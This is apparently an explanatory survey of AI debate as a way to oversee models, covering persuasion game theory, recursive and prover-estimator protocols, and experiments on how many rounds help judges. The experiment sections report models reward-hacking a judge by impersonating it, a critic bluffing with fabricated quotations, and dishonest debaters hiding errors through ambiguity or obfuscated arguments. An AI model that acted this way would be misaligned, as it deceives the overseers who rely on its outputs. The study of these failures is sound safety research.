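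An informed opponent does better than a random check. In the example with three facts, Bob would know which of the two claims was false and refute it, so the judge would make no mistakes. This is a small version of the argument for debate over consultancy.

### If the judge can ignore the rule

The analysis so far assumes that the listener announces a rule and sticks to it. But after the debate, the listener might prefer a different verdict from the one the rule gives, and debaters who expect this would argue differently.

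For the sequential rule in the table, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener can have good reason to follow it anyway. Suppose Alice presents the first fact that Bob can't beat, or her first favourable fact if he can beat them all. Bob answers with his first winning reply or, if he has none, with his first favourable fact. The listener can then reason as follows when Alice presents fact 1:

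| Bob's answer | What the listener can infer | Chance that Alice has the majority | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alice had no safe opening | 20% | Bob |
| 3 | Fact 2 favours Alice | 75% | Alice |
| 4 or 5 | Facts 2 and 3 favour Alice | 100% | Alice |

In each case the rule gives the more probable verdict. Each player's behaviour is a best response to the others', so their behaviours form an equilibrium.

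But the game has other equilibria, and one of them looks more natural. Alice presents the first fact that favours her, and Bob answers with the next fact that favours him. The listener assumes that any facts they skipped favour the other side. If only facts 1 and 2 favour Alice, she presents 1 and Bob answers with 3. The listener correctly infers that 2 favours Alice, counts two facts for her and one for Bob, and wrongly sides with her. In this equilibrium the listener makes seven mistakes instead of three, even though everyone is reasoning sensibly. An AI judge that reads a transcript and decides could end up in either of these equilibria or in none.

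Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove that with one speaker and two possible verdicts, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener willingly follows an optimal rule, so the listener never needs to be bound to it. They also show that this can fail when there is a third option. In their example, the listener can choose verdict 1, verdict 2 or no verdict, and the speaker prefers them in that order. The speaker can always make statement 1, but can make statement 2 only if verdict 2 is right. The best rule gives verdict 2 after statement 2 and no verdict after statement 1. Under this rule, the speaker makes statement 2 whenever possible, so the listener can infer from statement 1 that verdict 1 is right and will want to give it. But a speaker who expects that will always make statement 1. A judge who is allowed to abstain may therefore need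 to commit to a rule in advance.

Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, measure how much accuracy a listener can lose by not committing to a decision rule in advance. With one speaker and two verdicts, the best equilibrium without commitment is as accurate as the best binding rule, but the worst can be only half as accurate. They also show that finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Guaranteeing noticeably more than half the optimal accuracy is also NP-hard in general. A listener can achieve half by always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often.

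Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran experiments on how people play games of this type, varying commitment and whether information was verifiable. Subjects responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but not all of them behaved as it predicts in detail.

### If facts differ in weight, or debaters miss some

*Selected Facts* analyses a speaker who chooses which fact to reveal to a listener, with no binding rule for the choice. The facts have different weights, and the listener wants to accept if they are good enough on average. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, the speaker doesn't always reveal the strongest favourable fact. A judge who takes a modest argument as proof that nothing stronger exists would therefore sometimes be wrong.

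Inferences from silence are also unsafe if debaters overlook things, because the judge can't tell an oversight from an admission. In the sequential game, suppose Alice presents fact 1 and Bob has fact 2 but doesn't notice it. He answers with something else, and the listener concludes that fact 2 favours Alice. The list of three claims has the same weakness. If Bob has a 70% chance of noticing each false claim, independently of the others, the expected number of mistakes rises from zero to about 3.5, mostly in states where Alice has two facts and needs only one false claim. An AI debater working through a long text or program could easily miss 30% of false claims.

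Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, drop a different part of the assumption. Their debaters know their own arguments but may not know each other's. In their example, a politician wants to know whether productivity more often rose or fell after past minimum wage increases. Two economists with opposite aims each submit four historical cases, which the politician checks. One economist has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, so both can submit four genuine ones.

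The politician can still tell the two economists apart by adding an arbitrary requirement, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, which the economist with more cases is more likely to meet. More generally, the politician can announce a random ranking of every possible set of four cases and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist's best choice is then to submit their highest-ranked set, whatever the other has. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and 70 ways to choose four from 8. The wrong economist, who has 8 cases, therefore holds the top-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

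If the debaters do know each other's options, Heckett and Conitzer can make the error fall even faster as the gap between the two sides grows. They highlight some submissions at random, rank these above all the others, and decide in advance, also at random, which highlighted submission beats which. The weaker side will have few or no highlighted submissions, and the stronger side will probably have one that beats them all.

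These rules measure how many options each side has, so they help only if the right side has more verifiable arguments. In the minimum-wage example, the right side has more by definition, because the politician wants to know which side has more cases. On other questions, a debater could have many genuine examples and still be wrong, and the rules would then favour that debater.

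## How many rounds are needed when each round narrows the dispute to one claim?

When Alice lists three facts in Glazer and Rubinstein's game, Bob only has to point to a false one. If her argument has thousands of steps, she can't list them all for the judge. The debaters then need several rounds, each about a smaller part of the argument than the last, until the part is small enough for the judge to check.

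In 2019, researchers at OpenAI worked out rules for debates that narrow to one claim each round, with people standing in for the AI debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

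At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. This didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. To win, the honest debater had to focus the debate on the flaw in the other side's argument, and the dishonest debater could usually prevent this. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework.

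### Recursion

Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debaters pick one disagreement and argue only about that in the next round. Programmers call this recursion, because the same procedure applies to a smaller and smaller part of the original problem. A round goes like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
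3. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If any challenged objections remain, the debaters start a new round about one of them.
5. If none remain, or the debate has reached its depth limit (a round limit under another name), the judge decides who is right in the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

The rules don't specify who picks the objection in step 4. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick in their tests, as a worst case. Debaters could also number a piece of text and cite that number later, much like a rebuttal target, and the judge could trust that the citation was accurate.

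In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. The dishonest debater supports the claim by saying that five of them are no larger than 10, and the honest one says four. In the third round, the dishonest debater says that two primes lie between 5 and 10, and the honest one says only one does. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the numbers from 6 to 10, of which only 7 is prime, without counting all the primes up to 20.

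This works because the dishonest debater has to give a false count for at least one of the two ranges. If both counts were correct and added up to nine, nine would be the right total. The honest debater can therefore pick a range with a false count.

The rules are less clear about what a judge should infer when a debate ends early because one side has conceded every objection. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that each conceded objection would probably have held up, but they doubt this is right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, so a concession may show only that the other side didn't want to risk the whole debate on that point.

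### The number of rounds

Suppose Alice's argument is a chain of $N$ steps, each of which follows from the one before, and the judge can check $s$ steps directly. In each round, Alice divides the disputed stretch into $b$ equal parts by stating the intermediate result at each dividing point. Bob then picks a part that he says contains a mistake. After $k$ rounds, $N/b^k$ steps are still in dispute, so the debate needs

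$$k=\left\lceil \log_b \frac{N}{s} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. The opening, in which Alice states her conclusion and Bob denies it, adds one more. With 4,096 steps and a judge who can check four:

| Parts per round | Rounds needed | Steps in dispute after three rounds | Intermediate results Alice must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 64 | 15 |
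| 8 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 11 | 3 | at most 4 | 30 |

Doubling the length of an argument adds only one round of halving. If the judge can check four steps, a million-step argument needs 18 rounds. Experiments usually use three rounds, which are enough only if the argument has 32 steps or fewer. In a 4,096-step argument, three rounds leave 512 steps unchecked, and the judge has to guess from how plausible each side sounds.

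Splitting a claim into more parts per round reduces the number of rounds but makes each round harder to read. The judge also relies more on Bob, who has to find the mistake among eleven parts instead of two.

Few real arguments divide into equal steps, and a good critic can sometimes narrow them much faster. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. The reviewer could go straight to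 one function because the code was already written out.

The formula assumes that every intermediate result has a precise meaning and that the honest debater knows which part is wrong, but either assumption may not hold.

### Cross-examination

Imprecise wording caused trouble as soon as Barnes and colleagues introduced recursion. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together doesn't. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent disputed the increase, or the ice and air together if the opponent disputed the spill. Because the opponent has to choose one part of the argument to attack, the debater can then choose the meaning that makes that part true.

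Cross-examination means questioning a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. With a language model, this is done by running the model again without the later messages. The copy can't adapt its answer because it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack.

In the prime-counting example, the dishonest debater says that there are two primes "between 5 and 10" without saying whether 5 counts. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent, which answers that the range starts above 5. That makes the claim false, because 7 is the only prime left. If the copy had included 5, the claim would be true, but the dishonest debater would be counting 5 both in this range and in the one below it, so the honest debater would attack the addition instead. If several copies give conflicting answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

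A debater can ask a copy of its opponent the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to quote. This happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't use up a round, and the judge reads only what the debaters quote. People are harder to copy, so when one human debater suspected the other of changing a definition, Barnes and colleagues had them go back to the earlier point, fix the definition and replay the debate. They also suggested teams of two, in which one member would stay out of the room and could later answer the question without knowing what had happened since.

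The method may cause problems in training. An evasive debater does best when its own copies all give the same answers but its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium, so the models might keep changing strategy instead of settling on honest play.

### What more turns allow in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as they get larger. Irving and colleagues use it to describe which questions a debate could settle if the judge were a computer program. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Researchers treat this as a rough standard for what is practical.

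| Statements before the verdict | What the debate can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions that the judge can answer alone | P |
| One, by Alice | Whether some answer $x$ passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | Whether some $x$ passes whatever Bob replies | $\Sigma_2 P$ |
| A fixed number $n$ | The same with $n$ alternating statements | $\Sigma_n P$ |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Anything a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

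A sudoku puzzle is a familiar example of an NP problem, because it can be hard to solve even though anyone can quickly check a finished grid. The vacation debate has the two-statement form. Alice wins if she can name a destination $x$ that the judge $H$ prefers to every alternative $y$ that Bob could name:

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$", and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Most complexity theorists believe that each addition makes it possible to decide harder questions, though nobody has proved it.

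PSPACE includes problems that would take exponential time to solve directly. One is counting the primes below $2^{1000}$. No computer could test that many numbers, but the debaters can halve the range 1,000 times, after which the judge checks whether a single number is prime. Another is deciding which side can win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. For that problem, the debaters can play the game.

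The table shows how the number of statements has to grow as questions get longer. A designer can't use it to decide whether three rounds are enough for a particular question, because that question has a fixed length. Irving and colleagues also assume that debaters always find the best statement, even among exponentially many, and that the judge applies the right test without error. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

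Cross-examination lets debate, in theory, settle questions in NEXP, including some whose proofs would be exponentially long. Ordinary recursion fails on some of these because a single intermediate result can be too long for the judge to read. Any short description of that result is ambiguous, so a dishonest debater can keep changing what it means. Questioning earlier copies of the opponent lets the honest debater hold it to one version of the result without showing the judge all of it.

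In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian found a way to shorten some of these games. Using two competing debaters with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time judge, they solved PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a judge questioning a single debater would need. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that their method uses algebraic techniques that don't work when the judge's decisions come from a black box. Human judgement is a black box because nobody can write it down as a set of equations, so the savings probably don't carry over to debates with human judges.

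### Doubly-efficient debate

An honest debater that has to search exponentially many possibilities is of little practical use. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks like drafting a long contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft a model produces during training.

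They give two protocols for a computation of $T$ steps:

- **Halving.** Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. After about $\log_2 T$ rounds, the judge checks one step.
- **Writing everything out.** Alice writes down the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step and the earlier results that it uses.

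The second protocol needs only one round, however long the computation is. The judge checks a single step in both protocols, so the extra rounds in the halving protocol mainly save Alice from writing a long message. If Alice can produce the full argument and software can fetch any part of it, a debate doesn't need ten rounds to find a mistake among 4,096 steps.

Human judgement complicates this because people disagree. In one example, a model reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes one because of a flaw in its method. Alice predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the experimenters ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close to her prediction.

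Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if every prediction is off by at most a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$, but not with the length of the argument. This is an encouraging result about growth, though the numbers aren't practical. With $K=1$, the constants in the written protocol call for about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

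A greater limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time. For a large program, she would have to explain every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. Recursion lets her explain only the parts that Bob disputes.

### How much of the transcript a judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge has to read. They describe a computation as a network of $m$ simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's answer, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

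$$\log_2 m+3$$

For a computation with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits of a transcript of more than a million bits. Judges can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, any judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time can save at most about three bits.

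The same method works for much harder problems. After a longer debate, Alice can also write out the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge can then settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long would take around 20 bits of reading, however complex the problem. That is optimistic, since 20 is roughly the minimum, and their formula gives about 43 if the computation has $n^2$ gates. This is still very little, but the formula leaves out the context a person usually needs to understand even one step of an argument. The formula also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The study lists as an open question whether debates between language models can require so little reading.

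### Obfuscated arguments

All these protocols depend on an honest debater who can find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it. Extra rounds then don't help, because the debater who picks which part to discuss next has no good way of choosing.

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. Elizabeth Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew this had to be wrong if there was no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the mistake. The honest side could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, but then the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments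 against each other, which recursion is supposed to avoid.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She and Bob can both run a fast test that shows it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the large number's square root into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. Whatever range he picks, Alice divides it again and makes the same claim about the smaller ranges.

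Halving works badly if Bob has to guess which half contains a mistake. With one mistake in 4,096 steps, the four steps left at the end contain it with probability 4/4,096, so Alice wins about 1,023 debates for every one she loses. Even with 100 evenly spaced mistakes, Bob would find one only about 10% of the time. Stopping earlier would leave a stretch that is more likely to contain a mistake, but it would be too long for the judge to check.

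Judges can't solve this by rejecting every argument that is too large to check, because they would also reject correct ones. A judge can't tell a sound argument from a false one whose mistake nobody can find. Writing everything out prevents this particular trick, because Alice would have to show that she had tested every possible factor, and there are far too many to test.

### Prover-estimator debate

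The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that she is right. She gets a larger starting reward the more he agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
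3. Bob assigns probabilities to the different combinations of true and false subclaims. If these imply a different figure for the whole claim, Alice gains points on average when she predicted the direction of the difference and loses points when she got it wrong.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that.
5. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim, and Alice's score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's decision.

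The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She can gain from an error in his estimates only if she knows where it is and in which direction he is wrong.

Suppose she tries the prime number trick and divides the possible factors into four equally likely ranges. Bob knows that one range contains a factor but not which one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being empty. In ordinary recursion, he would have to pick a range and would lose three times out of four. Here Alice has to pick one and bet that 75% is too low. If the judge can settle the matter directly, she gains 0.25 when the range is empty and loses 0.75 when it isn't. Unless she can find the factor more reliably than Bob can, her average gain is

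$$0.75\times0.25-0.25\times0.75=0$$

An honest Alice can do better if, when Bob gives a low probability to a true claim, she picks the subclaim where he is furthest off. He then has to contradict himself in a later round or keep lying until the judge checks. The points increase each round, so she gains more when Bob is caught than she lost before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward without much more computing power than the prover. To show that the prover can win with a true answer, they assume that it can answer all the subclaims it introduces and that the argument is stable. The judge must also be reliable in the final check. The guarantee covers average results, so it is more useful for training than for settling one important question. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem caused by the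 definition of stability.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is the stability parameter. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they no longer formed a majority, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain where every step has to be right, each extra step adds another way to fail, so $\rho$ equals the number of steps.

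The protocol rejects a true argument if the prover can't find a stable way to divide it. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still win against false arguments. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of arguments that are hard to divide this way, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check a formal proof in these cases, and using debate only for questions with many separate pieces of evidence.

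Stability also determines how many debates it takes to train the models. With $d$ rounds, training takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before honest answers score noticeably higher than dishonest ones. For the chain of 4,096 steps, $\rho$ is 2 and there are ten rounds of halving, so training takes on the order of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ debates. The whole argument contains the same number of four-step pieces, so the protocol saves nothing for a chain like this.

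Using more parts per round reduces the number of rounds, but it gives Bob more work because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The proven upper limit on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3b}$, where $b$ is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for halving, about 17 million for eight parts, and about 69 billion for twelve studies of a drug. A trained model might need much less computation, but the most stable arguments tend to have many parts.

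## Do more rounds help a judge decide correctly?

An extra round can change a judge's accuracy only by changing verdicts. It corrects some wrong verdicts and spoils some right ones, so

$$\text{accuracy after}=\text{accuracy before}+\text{share corrected}-\text{share spoiled}$$

where both shares are fractions of all verdicts. If a third round corrects 7% of the verdicts and spoils 5%, accuracy rises by two points. It would rise just as much if the round corrected 2% and spoiled none, although the judge would have changed its mind only a sixth as often.

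A good judge has few wrong verdicts to correct and many right ones to spoil. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the round, $r$ the chance that the round corrects a wrong verdict, and $q$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The new accuracy is

$$a'=a+(1-a)\,r-a\,q$$

and the round helps only if

$$\frac{r}{q}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Another round makes a judge more accurate only if it corrects more verdicts than it turns from right to wrong. If the judge is right half the time, wrong verdicts have to change at a higher rate than right ones. If the judge is right 80% of the time, that rate has to be more than four times as high, and at 90%, more than nine times.

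If $r$ and $q$ stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards $r/(r+q)$ from any starting point. With $r=30\%$ and $q=10\%$, that is 75%. A judge who starts at 60% accuracy would reach 66% after one round and about 70% after two, while a judge who starts at 85% would drop to 81% after one round. In real debates, both rates probably fall as the debaters run out of new things to say.

### The early experiments

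In two 2022 experiments by Parrish's team, judges read either one argument for each answer or those arguments plus counter-arguments. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Adding a second turn therefore wasn't enough to make the format work, but a comparison across two experiments can't rule out a small benefit.

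The 2024 experiments by Khan's and Kenton's teams had more success, at least when the judge couldn't see the source text. Their main results compare a full three-round debate with consultancy or an unaided judge, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the second or third round.

These experiments influenced how later researchers set up their debates. Elasky and colleagues left out judge questions after they found in a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-122B that the questions had no significant effect on accuracy, in line with Khan's result. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns instead of the sequential turns they associate with Kenton's team, because a judge in their own earlier experiment had favoured the second speaker.

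### Full debates compared with openings alone

Elasky and colleagues tested this more directly in a comparison published in May 2026. The proposals are programs or solutions to logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. In the short version, the judge sees the proposal and the critic's opening, but not the two further speeches by each side.

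Most of the proposals are correct, so a judge who approved everything would have fairly high accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect proposals. They also reviewed how the judges reached their correct verdicts, and counted how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain of full debate over consultancy, macro-F1 points | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: openings only | Judge checks: full debate |
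|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In the first three rows, the short version did as well as the full debate. For the first pairing, Elasky and colleagues also reran the judging with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt, which gives four comparisons on the same debates:

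| Judge and prompt | Openings only, macro-F1 | Full debate, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The full debate never came out ahead. The differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the rebuttals probably did no harm either.

The verdicts in the two versions agreed 94–99% of the time, which limits how much the rebuttals could have mattered. If 6% of the verdicts changed, accuracy can't have moved by more than six percentage points in either direction. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the rebuttals, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript.

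That level of agreement may understate the rebuttals' influence, though. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, and in many debates it presumably does, because the models solve 60–74% of the problems on their own. In those debates, there is no disagreement for the rebuttals to resolve. If the critic agreed in three-quarters of the debates, a change in 6% of all verdicts could mean a change in up to 24% of the disputed ones. The rebuttals could be changing many of the disputed verdicts, but correcting about as many as they make wrong.

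Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where both debaters considered an answer correct and the judge accepted it after the openings, but then wrongly rejected it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and trust it over both debaters.

The critic's opening had a much larger effect. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, it cut approval of wrong proposals by 35 percentage points and raised approval of correct ones by 1.8 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, it cut approval of wrong proposals by 20.5 points and raised approval of correct ones by 12.3. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct proposals, and the opening raised its approval of these by 33.3 points, but it also raised approval of wrong ones by 8.5.

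### Adding a rebuttal during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests debate as a training method. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the reward comes from a judge model instead of human ratings. Reward hacking means the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

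A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were correct. The judge never saw the true answers and didn't change during training. The experiment compared the full exchange of solution, critique and reply with shorter versions that ended after the critique or after the solution.

The same model plays both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes. If Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

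Without a critic, Alice learned to cheat. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The judge's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell.

The judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial reliability for much longer with a critic than without one. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which may be the more useful result because someone training a model without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

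Adding Alice's reply did not help in preliminary runs with this judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With the weakened judge, the reply did help. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with a critique and a reply, less so with only a critique, and least with neither, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Alice learned almost as well from the weakened judge with a critique and a reply as from the normal judge with only a critique.

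The transcripts suggest why. When Alice could not reply, Bob learned to bluff the weakened judge by making up quotations from her solution and claiming that she had misread the question. The judge often believed him. A reply lets Alice point out that she never wrote the quoted words. In terms of the identity, Bob's bluffs spoil verdicts on correct solutions, and Alice's reply restores some of them.

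Her replies weren't admirable either, since she used bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments, and the researchers call this tentative evidence for extra turns.

### Word limits on critiques

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers think that training with debate will lead to this kind of judge hacking unless the protocol restricts the players.

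Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on every turn except Alice's solution all worked about equally well, with a penalty that grew with the number of excess words. At 150 words, Bob, the critic, became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy didn't suffer. No run used a limit between 150 words and none at all, so the length at which Bob takes over is unknown.

A short limit also makes it harder for Bob to explain a subtle mistake. An extra round could give him more space but would also give him another chance to bluff. The experiment doesn't show whether two critiques of 75 words are better than one of 150, because no run varied the number of rounds while keeping the total length the same.

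### Selecting solutions instead of training

Arcadia Alignment studies debate as a training method. Training runs are expensive, so its paper *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) instead selects the highest-scoring of ten solutions, which roughly imitates how training favours solutions that score well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored each solution by estimating the chance that it was correct. The researchers calculated how often the highest-scoring solution of ten would actually be correct.

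The test used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (logic puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean). When the judge saw only the solutions to the programming problems, stronger selection made the winning solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique prevented this. Adding a reply further improved accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs.

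Debate did better than letting the model think for longer before answering on programming and logic puzzles, so the gains there didn't come just from extra computation. Longer thinking did better than debate on Lean proofs, which a program can check anyway. The reply made the judge more likely to accept Lean proofs, but fewer of the selected proofs were valid, so it must have helped some bad proofs more than good ones.

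But part of the benefit may come from averaging. The judge scores each solution only once when there is no debate, but a solution's score is an average over 50 readings with critiques and can be an average over 1,000 with replies. An average is less noisy than a single score, so the judge would pick better solutions even if no single critique were very useful. In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers reports that averaging over ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with a reply. A debate with one critique and one reply would lose the benefit of averaging.

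Arcadia Alignment also found that a critic following a prompt worked about as well as one selected for winning. But in the preliminary results of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. A fixed critic may work against the best of ten solutions but fail against a model that has thousands of attempts to learn its weaknesses.

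### Does the critic have to attack?

The three experiments had different results for rebuttals, probably in part because their critics have different jobs. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic may agree with the proposer, and when it makes a mistake, it usually accepts a wrong answer instead of inventing an objection to a correct one. A proposer with a correct answer therefore has few false objections to reply to.

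Arcadia Alignment forbids its critic to concede, even when the solution is correct. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the standard prompt told the critic, Bob, to confirm correct solutions, but Bob received more reward for attacking them. Bob conceded often at first and rarely by the end of training. Both designs produce false objections, which a reply can correct.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a concurrent experiment that fits this explanation. Another team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve easier mathematics problems in debates with a critic. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so most of the solutions the critic saw may have contained no mistakes.

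This suggests that a designer should choose the number of rounds and the critic's incentives together. A critique alone may be enough if the critic gains nothing by objecting to a correct answer, but the other side needs a chance to reply if the critic is rewarded for every rejection.

### Verdicts and rewards

The experiments also measure different things. Elasky and colleagues test whether the judge gives the right verdict, while the other two experiments test whether the judge's scores lead to better solutions. A rebuttal can improve the scores without changing any verdicts.

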